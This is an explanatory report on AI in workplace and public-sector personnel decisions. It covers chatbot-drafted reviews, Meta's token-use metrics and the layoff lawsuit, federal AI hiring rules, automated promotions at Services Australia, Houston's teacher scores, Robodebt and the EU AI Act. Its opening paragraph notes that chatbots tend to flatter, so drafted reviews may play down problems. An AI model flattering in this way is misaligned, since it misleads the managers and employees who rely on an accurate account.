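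The main argument for using chatbots to draft performance reviews is that managers have too little time. Benjamin Levick, who leads AI at the card company Ramp, told Carrier Management that he would feel bad if his manager spent the few hours available reading 2% of his work and based the review on that. A chatbot's summary of the whole year could also reduce the weight given to recent events. But chatbots tend to flatter, so a draft may play down problems, and employees may dismiss praise if they doubt it came from their boss.

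JPMorgan's rule leaves the rating to a person, but it is hard to keep the drafted text from influencing it. A manager who reads a fluent draft about "inconsistent delivery" before choosing a rating will probably be influenced by it. She could choose the rating first, but she would then have to do so without the help of the summary.

In *An AI Performance Review with Significant Impact*, an anonymous employee describes a review that put them in the bottom 3% of their company and cost them their bonus and any pay rise. The review referred to the employee as "The Author". The employee concluded that their manager had given Google's Gemini chatbot the employee's own summary of the year and feedback from colleagues. The human-resources department replied that managers were allowed to use AI to help with reviews. When the employee gave Gemini the same documents, it produced a much more balanced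 review, which the employee took as proof that the manager had edited the original to do harm.

Nobody has verified this account, and the last inference is weak because a language model can give quite different answers to the same prompt. The writer had no way to tell whether the harsh passages came from the manager or from the first draft, which made the review difficult to contest.

Other software assigns the rating itself. Talent Signal, from the payroll company Rippling, analyses new employees' work, such as code or replies to customers, from their first 90 days and labels each person "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention". Managers can respond with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

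### AI use as a measure of performance

Some employers now assess how much or how well their staff use AI. Carrier Management gives the consulting firm KPMG and the e-commerce company Shopify as examples. Meta's head of personnel announced in November 2025 that performance reviews would consider "AI-driven impact" from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *‘Core priority’* (2025).

Employers can measure how much their employees use AI more easily than they can measure the impact of that use. AI companies meter the use of their models in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, so an employer can count each person's tokens automatically. Meta had dashboards of AI use and labels such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled" for different levels of adoption.

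These figures became part of a legal dispute after Meta announced about 8,000 layoffs in 2026. Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000* that 26 of the affected employees sued. They claim that Meta used keystroke and activity data, token dashboards and algorithmically assisted rankings to help choose whom to lay off. All 26 had taken protected leave, such as parental or medical leave, and they argue that nobody on leave can build up such scores. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, one plaintiff says her AI-adoption score fell because the system treated her leave as a gap in use.

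If this is true, the system calculated the metric wrongly. Suppose everyone in a team uses 10 million tokens for each month they work, and one member is on leave for two months of a quarter. Her quarterly total is 10 million and everyone else's is 30 million, so she comes last. Dividing each total by months worked would give everyone the same score.

Meta says that people made all the layoff decisions and denies choosing whom to dismiss based on AI usage. Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* that a judge declined to halt the layoffs in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut Meta's account. The judge did not decide whether the scores played any part in the layoffs.

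### How workers adapt to a metric

Workers who know how their employer measures them can raise their scores without improving their work. Fortune (2026) connects this with Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Cheon and Erickson collected many examples of workers gaming the scanning system in Amazon's warehouses. A worker with ten copies of a book is supposed to scan one, shelve it and repeat. One interviewee instead scanned a copy and the shelf ten times, then shelved the whole pile, which made him look very fast. He would also ask a friend at the next station to scan an item for him so that he could rest for a few minutes without a recorded gap. Another interviewee printed the barcodes of distant shelves and scanned them without walking there.

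Some of these tricks may save effort, and Cheon and Erickson think Amazon has little reason to stop them because they mostly serve its interest in high rates. But others leave colleagues with the slower work. If the system gives a picker a route with long walks, she can log out for five minutes until it assigns the route to someone else. This raises her rate and lowers the colleague's, and the warehouse ships no more than before. If the employer then ranks the two workers, the colleague may get the warning. If it raises the target because rates have improved, workers who do not use the tricks will find it harder to keep up.

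Office staff have done much the same with tokens. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by the tokens they used, which Fortune reports came to more than 60 trillion in 30 days. Some staff prompted AI tools more often just to raise their numbers, according to Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment*. An engineer at Microsoft told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that he inflated his use because he did not want to appear to use too little, so a high count may reflect worry rather than enthusiasm.

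Amazon told its employees that token use would not affect their reviews, but several said they thought managers were watching it anyway. In September 2026, Meta told its engineers that it would not use token counts or adoption dashboards to measure their impact. Meta also says it never used labels such as "AI Native" in evaluations.

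## What governments delegate, as employers and in daily administration

The insurance company that hired Samir could choose its staff by almost any method that did not break discrimination, data-protection or employment law. A government agency hiring for the same job would also have to follow other rules, which limit how it can use software.

### What is different about a public employer

Most public services must hire and promote on merit, which means choosing the candidate best able to do the job. According to the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022), an Australian agency must compare candidates' work-related qualities with those the job genuinely requires. It must also tell candidates the criteria, document the comparison, and produce a signed selection report. An agency will struggle to do any of this if it does not know what a vendor's test measures.

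Public employees also often have stronger rights to be told the reasons for a decision and to appeal it. In the United States, most private employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, but a public employer usually has to tell an employee with a protected job why it wants to dismiss her and let her respond first. Courts treat such a job as a kind of property, which the Constitution forbids the state to take without due process. Australian public servants can ask the Merit Protection Commissioner, an independent official, to review promotions, performance ratings and findings of misconduct.

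The public can also demand records from government that a company could keep private. US federal agencies must list their current and planned uses of AI and share the list with the public as far as practicable, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Policy* of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency.

The state both uses these systems and regulates them. OPM supplies hiring software to other agencies, advises them on which AI uses need extra safeguards, and oversees their hiring. It also wants them to hire faster, which gives it some reason to interpret the safeguards narrowly.

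### AI in US federal personnel work

The White House Office of Management and Budget combines the agencies' lists of AI uses in its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. The lists leave out classified and sensitive uses and include planned ones, so an entry does not prove that a tool is in use. An applicant can learn from them that an agency has a screening tool, but they are not designed to show how the tool handled her application.

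Agencies can already use USA Class, an AI tool that drafts position descriptions. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) offers it at no extra cost to every agency that uses USA Staffing, the government's hiring system. The tool was trained on thousands of existing federal position descriptions, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Announces AI-Powered Hiring Tool USA Class*. An official at the General Services Administration has also said that AI helps staff classify jobs (Government Executive, 2026).

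A job description influences the job's pay grade and the qualifications that applicants need, so an outdated requirement copied from an old description could exclude many people before any screening starts. Officials are supposed to catch this by reviewing the draft before they adopt it. USA Class therefore only produces recommendations, and is far from an AI agent that carries out a whole process by itself.

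Other features have so far only been announced. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* promises better search and plainer job titles in its hiring tools. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, the agency's director, Kupor (2026), also lists USA Performance, the staff appraisal system, among the tools that will get new AI features. This does not establish that AI already helps rate federal employees. According to Federal News Network, OPM regards most uses of AI in promotions, performance management and discipline as "high-impact", the category that requires extra safeguards. Two outside experts who spoke to the outlet doubted that federal personnel offices have enough staff and training to take on new AI tools.

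AI's role in the federal workforce reductions of 2025 is much less clear. In February, the government emailed its employees to ask what they had done the previous week. NBC News, citing three unnamed sources, reported a plan to feed the answers into an AI system that would assess whether the jobs were necessary. Elon Musk, who was leading the cost-cutting drive, called the email a "pulse check". Wired reported that his team was also editing AutoRIF, an older military program for carrying out layoffs. Such a program does not need AI, because federal rules already rank staff for layoffs by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings. Neither report showed that an AI system had chosen who lost a job.

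### Automated promotions at Services Australia

Better evidence comes from Services Australia, the agency that pays the country's welfare benefits. In December 2020, it advertised jobs at two middle grades and received about 18,000 applications. To save staff time, it outsourced selection to a recruitment firm and tried a fully online process with automated and AI-assisted techniques. No selection panel read the applications or interviewed anyone.

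Applicants took a series of online assessments, including psychometric tests, questionnaires and self-recorded video answers. They had to reach a benchmark in each assessment to move on to the next. Their rating in the last one decided whether they entered a pool of candidates approved for promotion, and at which grade. A design like this can exclude good candidates, since someone who did very well in three assessments but narrowly failed the fourth would be eliminated. The Merit Protection Commissioner advises that judging candidates using several techniques together is likely to be more accurate than relying on one.

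Services Australia promoted 747 public servants from the pools. Unsuccessful colleagues made 279 applications for review, and independent committees examined 115 of the promotions. A committee can overturn a promotion only if it finds that someone who asked for the review had more merit than the person promoted. The committees overturned 11 promotions, or 9.6% of those they examined.

The same office reviewed 269 promotions across the public service that year and overturned 12. Outside the Services Australia round, it overturned one of 154, or 0.65%, close to the previous year's rate of 0.66%. Promotions from the automated round were therefore about 15 times as likely to be overturned on review as the others. The gap is smaller against the 2024–25 rate, as committees overturned 3% of reviewed promotions that year, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Merit in the APS*.

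The true share of mistakes among all 747 promotions may be lower or higher than 9.6%. People who ask for a review may have unusually strong cases, which would make the true rate lower. But the committees compared each promoted person only with colleagues who had challenged the decision, and applicants from outside the public service had no right to a review, so some mistakes may have been missed. The figures also cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of outsourcing or of the sequence of benchmarks.

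The review committees reassessed the candidates without examining the software, and established that the process had often failed to find the best candidate. Services Australia then changed its process for future rounds. The Commissioner suggests that agencies run a conventional selection alongside a new automated one at first, which might have revealed the problem before anyone was promoted.

Automated or AI-assisted recruitment tools were already fairly common in 2022, when a survey of 66 Australian agencies found that 15 had used them in the past year (Riotact, 2022). Regulations let the Commissioner review some selection processes without waiting for an employee to apply (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). This matters for faults that affect many people, possibly without any of them noticing.

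### Scores that Houston's teachers could not check

Public schools in the United States have judged teachers by another kind of automated score, called value-added, which is meant to measure how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test results. A statistical model predicts each pupil's result from the pupil's earlier tests and how similar pupils did. The teacher's score is roughly the average difference between the actual and predicted results.

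Suppose a teacher has 25 pupils, and the model predicts an average of 70 points. They average 73, so her score is +3. But illness, lucky guesses and trouble at home also affect results. If such influences typically move one pupil's result by 10 points, they will move the average of 25 pupils by about 10/√25 = 2 points. Allowing for twice that margin in each direction, her true contribution could be anywhere from −1 to +7, so the score does not show that she is better than average. A typing error could also wipe out nearly all of her gain. If someone enters one pupil's 80 as 8, the class average falls by 72/25, or about 2.9 points.

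Houston's school district used scores of this kind, calculated by the software company SAS, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected the argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, reasoning that the Constitution lets governments use fairly crude tools.

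However, the judge let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial. SAS kept its formulas and code secret, and the district conceded that nobody could independently verify the scores, so a teacher facing dismissal had no way to check hers. Even when someone found an error, the district would not promptly correct it, because a new calculation could change other teachers' scores. The judge accepted that SAS was entitled to its trade secrets, but said a court could protect them and still stop the district from basing dismissals on secret formulas.

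The parties settled later that year, so no trial decided whether the district had violated the teachers' rights. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The ruling would not have helped Ana, the warehouse worker whose employer dismissed her over a missing code, because the constitutional right to due process protects people against the state, not against private companies.

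### How Robodebt calculated debts

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It applied to benefit recipients, not staff, and used a fixed rule instead of AI. Supervision failed even though the rule was simple and several bodies had the power to examine it.

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what she earns in each fortnight. The tax office's data from employers often showed only her total earnings over a much longer period, sometimes a year. The scheme's software compared this total with the income she had declared. If she did not explain a difference, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method known as income averaging.

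Suppose Mia has no work for the first 13 fortnights of a year and receives a benefit. She then gets a job and earns A$1,000 in each of the other 13. Averaging spreads that A$13,000 over the whole year, which gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If the benefit rules let her earn A$300 a fortnight and deduct 50 cents for each dollar above that, the software calculates an overpayment of A$100 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Mia now owes A$1,300, or A$1,430 with the scheme's 10% penalty, although she declared her income correctly.

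### How the scheme removed human checks

The Department of Human Services, later Services Australia, had compared its records with tax data for years, but a difference used to give an official only a reason to look into the case. Officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay records. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, describes this process in the overview of its final report, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces.

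The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken more than 43 years to process at the old pace. The predicted savings were to come from recovering overpayments, but depended on doing the work online with as few staff as possible. Recipients now had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

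Many recipients did not respond. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to apply to most people. Some letters went to old addresses. Other recipients logged on and confirmed that their annual income was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it.

The Royal Commission concluded that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But having a person involved was not enough, because officials who handled cases by hand in an early version of the scheme also relied on the tax data when a recipient did not answer. The old system had protected people because it was an official's job to find out what each person had actually earned. In the same decade, an automated unemployment system in the US state of Michigan wrongly accused thousands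 of people of fraud.

### The warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, first warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the proposal would need new legislation. By March, the version for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. Cabinet's budget committee approved the proposal that month.

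The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. By the end of the year it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Officials had previously reviewed about that many files in a year. Recipients, journalists and lawyers complained that the debts were wrong and possibly unlawful.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in January 2017, and the department paused the online system to fix some of its problems. In April, after officials had misled his office about the 2014 legal advice, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law. The scheme then resumed, although tribunals rejected income averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels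 systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A tribunal could cancel the debt in the case before it, but the department kept using income averaging on everyone else.

In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging that November, and later cancelled existing debts and repaid the money. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

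### Who was responsible

The Royal Commission found that public servants had gone to great lengths to deliver the savings ministers wanted, and that some had acted dishonestly to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had failed to make sure Cabinet was properly informed. Morrison rejected the findings against him. The Commission also criticised the bodies that should have acted as a check, including the Ombudsman and the information commissioner, for doing nothing effective to stop the scheme.

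In 2024, an investigation by the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Two former heads of the department accounted for 25 of these breaches but faced no penalty because they had left the public service, according to The Conversation's *Two former federal departmental heads breached public service code 25 times*. One of them, Renée Leon, insisted she had acted with integrity. The Commissioner noted that some junior and front-line staff had raised concerns, but their superiors had not listened.

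The Royal Commission had also referred six people, including Morrison, to the country's anti-corruption agency. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The agency cleared Morrison and the other three of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions to the investigation cannot be used as evidence in criminal proceedings and there was too little other evidence.

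Robodebt was not quite an accountability gap, because investigators did identify people who could have stopped it. But they did so years later, and few of those people faced penalties. The software was simple enough that anyone who knew the rule could have worked through Mia's case on paper. The outside supervisors depended on officials for information about the scheme's legal basis, and some of those officials misled them.

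The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to have them reviewed, and make the underlying rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to monitor and audit such systems, and proposed legally requiring officials to help with the Ombudsman's investigations.

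## The case for supervision by the organisation that uses the system

The earliest warnings about Robodebt came from the government's own lawyers and pilot programmes, while outside bodies took years to establish what some officials already knew. Although the case may seem to settle the question against letting an organisation supervise its own system, people who favour such supervision conclude that faults are easiest to catch where the evidence first appears, and that bad internal control should be improved.

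The insurance company that hired Samir shows why this might be right. It knows that its complaints line needs patience more than speed, which a regulator or vendor would have to ask about, and it has records of how past recruits turned out. A bad hire costs it money in wasted training, lost customers and another round of recruitment. If the software starts rejecting good applicants, the insurer can change a setting the next day, while a lawsuit might take years. However, the insurer loses money mainly on people it hires by mistake, because rejecting a good applicant costs it almost nothing as long as somebody else fills the job.

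Supporters also point to the harm caused by delay. Adam Starr, chief information officer at the federal personnel agency OPM, writes that federal hiring takes 87 days on average, compared with a target of 80. He blames incentives. A personnel officer who tries an AI tool risks accusations of misuse, while the benefits of faster hiring go to others. Gabe Menchaca of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, similarly says in Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026) that agencies have learned to wait for OPM's approval even when they are free to experiment.

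Delay also keeps the old method in place, with whatever biases it has. Suppose that recruiters wrongly reject 30 of every 100 suitable applicants and a new tool would wrongly reject 20. If outside approval takes a year, and 2,000 suitable people apply in that time, the delay leads to 200 more wrongful rejections. But if the tool would wrongly reject 40 of every 100, the delay prevents 200. The argument therefore works only if the tool is better than the recruiters, and somebody has to measure whether it is.

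### What employers' organisations ask for

In Europe, the dispute is mainly about whether the EU needs a new law. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament's INL on AI at work* (2025), which several business groups supported, urged Parliament to reject the proposed legislation attached to its December 2025 report. Bitkom (2025), a German association of digital companies, argued that a new law would duplicate the EU's general law on AI (the AI Act), its data-protection law and its directive on platform work. The *Position paper on AI and algorithmic management at work* (2026) from BDA, the German employers' confederation, argues that collective agreements should take precedence over additional EU legislation because they can best reflect the needs of each country and sector.

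These groups want existing law to set general duties and leave employers to carry them out. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) stresses that the AI Act already requires human oversight and binds both vendors and employers throughout a system's life. Avoiding duplication may be a good reason not to pass another law, but it isn't evidence that employers supervise their systems well.

BusinessEurope's *Algorithmic management at work* (2023) opposed new legislation partly on the grounds that few traditional workplaces used such systems and that the data were poor. The OECD's survey of managers has since shown that the tools are common in Europe, which weakens this argument.

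The European Commission has accepted part of the employers' case. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*, the Commission says any EU action must avoid duplicating existing law but leaves room for "targeted complementary measures". The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted* reports that the Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act may include rules on transparency in automated decisions and limits on monitoring.

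### Supervision by results

In one version of this view, the employer should spend less time reviewing single decisions and more time measuring how the system performs across all of them. Suppose a fault causes the software to flag 2% of a company's staff wrongly. A manager who reviews 20 cases has only a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of seeing any of these errors, and one who does see an error may take it for a one-off. An analyst at head office who examines 5,000 cases will find about 100 errors, and may notice that most come from the same workbench.

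Good overall results do little for the people in the 2%. Ana would not get her warehouse job back just because the software was right about most of her colleagues. The employer also never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Supervision by results therefore suits frequent decisions whose errors show up quickly and are easy to undo, such as weekly rotas. Someone still needs to examine each dismissal.

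### How an organisation controls a system

Internal control begins before the employer buys or builds anything and continues until it stops using the system. Job titles vary, but a sensible division of the work would look like this:

| Step | Who does it | What they should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to predict | The department that needs the staff, with an analyst | Why the target reflects good work |
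| Validate the scores | An analyst or psychologist who did not build the system | How scores compare with later job performance |
| Run a trial beside human decisions | The personnel department | Both methods' results for the same people |
| Set thresholds | A senior manager who answers for the outcome | The likely errors at each cut-off |
| Log overrides | Recruiters and line managers | Each departure from a recommendation, with a reason |
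| Monitor for drift | The data team | Regular tests, including after every update |
| Hear appeals | Someone who took no part in the decision | The result, and a search for others with the same problem |
| Retrain | The vendor or data team | A new validation before the new version goes live |
| Agree terms with the vendor | Buyers and lawyers, with the data team's advice | Rights to test, to receive notice of changes and to leave |
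| Switch the system off | A named executive | A working alternative |

The choice of target matters because the software will optimise for exactly that target. The insurer could predict which applicants will handle calls fastest, but this might favour people who end calls before solving the problem. Predicting whose customers will call back least often about the same problem would be closer to what the insurer wants.

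To validate the scores, the insurer could give 200 new recruits the test, hide the results from their managers and wait a year. Suppose 60 of the 100 higher scorers turn out to be good at the job, compared with 45 of the 100 lower scorers. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the test probably predicts performance, but it's unclear how well. A firm that hires 20 people a year could learn very little from its own data and would have to rely on evidence from the vendor. The argument that the deployer holds the best data therefore applies mainly to large employers.

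For the trial, recruiters and software each choose 100 of the same 1,000 applicants without seeing the other's choices. If they agree on 60, each has chosen 40 people the other did not. The insurer interviews all 80, using interviewers who don't know which method chose whom. If 24 of the software's 40 do well and 16 of the recruiters' 40 do, the software did better on the cases where the choice of method mattered.

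The cut-off score determines who bears the system's errors. Suppose the insurer estimates from a sample that 200 of the 1,000 applicants are suitable. A cut-off of 70 lets through 250 people, of whom 140 are suitable. A cut-off of 60 lets through 400, of whom 175 are suitable. With the lower cut-off, recruiters find 35 more suitable people but have to read another 150 applications, which takes 25 hours at ten minutes each. A vendor can calculate these figures, but the insurer should decide whether finding those 35 people is worth 25 hours of its recruiters' time.

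Once the system is running, override logs can reveal faults that no single manager would see. If managers reject 3% of all recommended warnings but 40% of those for the damaged-parcel bench, something is probably wrong with how the software treats that bench. If the log shows no overrides, the software may be excellent, or the managers may be confirming everything.

Drift is a change over time that makes a system less accurate than it was at launch. The applicants may change, for example by starting to write their CVs with chatbots, or the vendor may change the software. The organisation can catch a change in the software by keeping a fixed set of old cases and rerunning them after every update. If Ana's employer had done this with the previous month's scans, it would have seen the scores of everyone at the bench fall sharply.

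Appeals can also improve the system if the organisation looks for other people with the same problem, which the department behind Robodebt failed to do. Retraining can help when a model has become outdated, but it in effect produces a new system, so an employer that doesn't validate it again no longer knows how well it works.

An employer that buys a system can do much of this only if the vendor cooperates. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets out the rules for the US government's own use of AI. This memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), known as M-25-21, encourages agencies to document the system's limits and the source of its data, and to check that vendors have not trained the system on the test cases, which would make it look better than it is. It also advises them to consider contract terms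 that prevent dependence on one vendor. An agency that cannot inspect the model must test it from outside, for example by submitting cases and examining the outputs.

### The steps that organisations skip

The clearest evidence on skipped steps comes from governments, which have to publish more than companies do. Robodebt's poorly evaluated pilots are one example. In the United States, *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that the main federal rules on AI required of agencies. Nearly half of agencies had not published the required list of their AI uses. Some may have done the work without publishing proof, but outsiders could not tell.

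Langevin attributes such gaps largely to a lack of staff. Large agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security have review teams and established procedures, while the small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC was still developing its procedures. Incentives probably matter too, because validation and trials delay a promised launch, and monitoring may be nobody's job once the project team moves on. Companies face similar pressures, but there is less evidence on which steps they skip.

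### The principal-basis test

M-25-21 makes each federal agency the main supervisor of its own AI. It requires stricter safeguards for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's access to employment. It presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for hiring, pay, promotion, performance management, dismissal or recommended discipline. An agency can depart from this presumption if an official explains in writing to its chief AI officer why the use does not fit the definition.

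Agencies must apply seven practices to a high-impact use:

- test the system before deployment;
- write an impact assessment;
- monitor performance and harmful effects;
- train the people who operate the system;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- offer human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

The impact assessment compares the system with the existing process. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help to develop the system must examine it, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB. Without a waiver, the agency must stop using AI that does not comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions, but agencies must still apply the practices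 where feasible.

These rules are looser than those of the previous administration. Langevin notes that M-25-21 dropped the duty to notify the public in plain language and the option to opt out, and lets agencies decide how often to reassess a system. M-25-21 also excludes software that follows only rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule, so a similar scheme would not trigger these safeguards.

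Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses in their 2025 inventories, according to Government Executive (2026). *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an independent compilation of the same data, counts another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. If this count is right, agencies removed about a fifth of these 555 uses from the stricter high-impact category. The figures cover all kinds of government AI and do not show whether those decisions were correct.

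### The memo of 27 August 2026

OPM thought agencies were still too cautious. Its director, Kupor, sent all agency heads a memo advising them to adopt AI throughout the hiring process and explaining how he understood the principal-basis test. The memo gives OPM's opinion, developed in consultation with OMB, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. Each agency still has to assess and document its own uses of AI.

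Kupor lists four uses that are generally not high-impact, provided that agencies meet certain conditions.

| Use | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Drafting job descriptions, announcements, requirements and interview questions | Officials review, validate and adopt the text before using it |
| Supporting the evaluation of applicants, including CV screening and summaries | An official reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis |
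| Checking the file before a job offer | The AI only points out possible problems, and an official verifies any that could exclude the candidate |
| Analysing completed hiring in aggregate | No decision about an individual depends on the analysis |

The test is "functional, not formal", so it depends on what actually justifies the decision, and an official's signature is not enough. Suppose Samir applies for a federal job that requires two years of customer service experience, and the AI reports that he has none. If the official reads his application, considers his six years at a hotel reception and reaches her own conclusion, the record justifies her decision. If she copies the AI's reason without checking it, the AI's output is the principal basis for her decision, and the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

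The same applies when officials routinely approve the AI's outputs without independently reviewing the record. The agency must then apply the seven practices or obtain a waiver. The memo contains no procedure for reopening decisions that officials have already approved this way, and it gives applicants no new rights enforceable in court. Applicants can still use the correction procedures that other rules provide.

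An appendix applies the same reasoning to AI that scores or ranks candidates. OPM presumes this use is high-impact, but says it typically isn't if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. The official may review how the AI arrived at the score "in summary form". If nobody can trace the score, the use is probably high-impact even if an official certifies it. This standard would be hard to meet with a language model that gives an applicant 78 out of 100 without a reliable account of how it reached that number.

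Some duties apply regardless of classification. Before deployment and periodically afterwards, agencies must verify that AI-assisted steps apply veterans' preference correctly, are accessible to people with disabilities, protect personal data and leave records that an auditor can check. Applicants found ineligible must still be able to ask the agency to reconsider.

### The objection that influence is enough

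The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, welcomed the memo's clear instructions but objected to how it treats the evaluation of applicants. Its analyst Quinn Anex-Ries, quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), argues that a tool can greatly affect an outcome without counting as high-impact. A tool's summary or recommendation is likely to influence who gets a job, yet the agency may not have to test the tool in advance or monitor it for harm. He adds that the high-impact label only requires sensible safeguards and does not forbid a tool.

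The memo also states that the label is not a ban. It answers the main objection, that human oversight alone does not exempt a tool, by requiring that the official be able to justify the decision from the record and be confident of reaching the same result from the source documents. On this reading, the AI may draw her attention to certain facts, but the decision must rest on those facts.

This account of what justifies a decision is reasonable, but it does not fully answer CDT's point about influence. An official who first reads "no customer service experience" may then read Samir's CV less generously, even if she reads all of it. M-25-21 itself says that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision. Menchaca told Federal News Network that CV screening would probably be the hardest part of the guidance to apply, because an AI, like a personnel officer without expertise in the job,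 can miss what a specialist would notice.

The exemption also conflicts with the aim of saving time. Suppose 500 people apply and an official needs ten minutes to read each application, or about 83 hours in total. If the AI marks the relevant passages and reduces this to six minutes, the agency saves 33 hours and the official still reads the record. If she spends one minute on each summary and reads nothing else, the agency saves 75 hours, but the AI's output is now the principal basis for her decisions. An agency under pressure to hire faster has a reason to let officials start reading only the summaries.

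The agency may not notice if officials only ratify the tool's output. It classifies the tool by how officials are supposed to work, but ratification only becomes visible once they are using it. Ongoing monitoring is one of the seven practices, so an agency that has classified a tool as not high-impact does not have to apply it. The memo partly closes this gap by making sampling for accuracy a condition of exempting CV screening. Its model form also commits the agency to reconsider if tests or audits show that the review is not working as described. But the form is optional, and a sample showing that the AI is accurate would not show whether anyone had read the applications.

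## The case for supervision by public authorities and courts

OPM's memo leaves each federal agency to decide whether its own hiring tool needs stricter safeguards, while OPM presses agencies to hire faster. Supporters of supervision by public authorities and courts think every deployer has a similar conflict of interest. The insurer in Samir's case loses almost nothing by rejecting a good applicant, so even if it is honest, it may never look for wrongful rejections.

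A rejected applicant has a reason to investigate the decision but very little information to work with. Samir would get a short email with no score and no way to compare himself with the applicants who went through. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* say many applicants don't know that an employer uses AI, which may explain why so few have sued. In *Regulating AI at Work*, Adams-Prassl gives the example of firms that search criminal records for employers. Their reports frequently contain errors, such as confusing the applicant with somebody else, and hardly anyone checks them before the employer reads them.

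An outside body can also combine evidence that no single employer has. Suppose a vendor's hiring tool passes 24% of younger applicants and 20% of equally qualified older ones. At an employer with 100 applicants in each group, chance alone could move the gap by about 12 percentage points either way, so a four-point gap could easily be chance. Across 100 such employers, that margin shrinks to about 1.2 points, too little to explain the gap. The vendor could make this comparison if its contracts gave it the data, but it would be gathering evidence against itself. A court can order companies to hand over records, pay compensation and stop a practice. Some regulators can demand records without waiting for anyone to sue.

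### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems much like other products that can injure people, with more duties for the more dangerous ones. Its "high-risk" category includes AI that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. It also includes AI that employers use to decide working terms, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance.

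A listed system can be exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their performance at work. A tool that grades applicants from A to D would probably count as profiling, even if the vendor says the grades only help prepare a recruiter's decision.

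The Act divides the duties between the "provider", usually the vendor, and the deployer.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess the risks, check the training data, document the system and certify that it meets the rules | Inform affected workers and their representatives |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority |
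| During use | Monitor performance and correct faults | Follow the instructions, watch for problems and keep logs for at least six months |
| Towards the individual | Give the deployer the information it needs to interpret outputs | Tell applicants and workers that the system is used on them, and explain its role in a decision if they ask |

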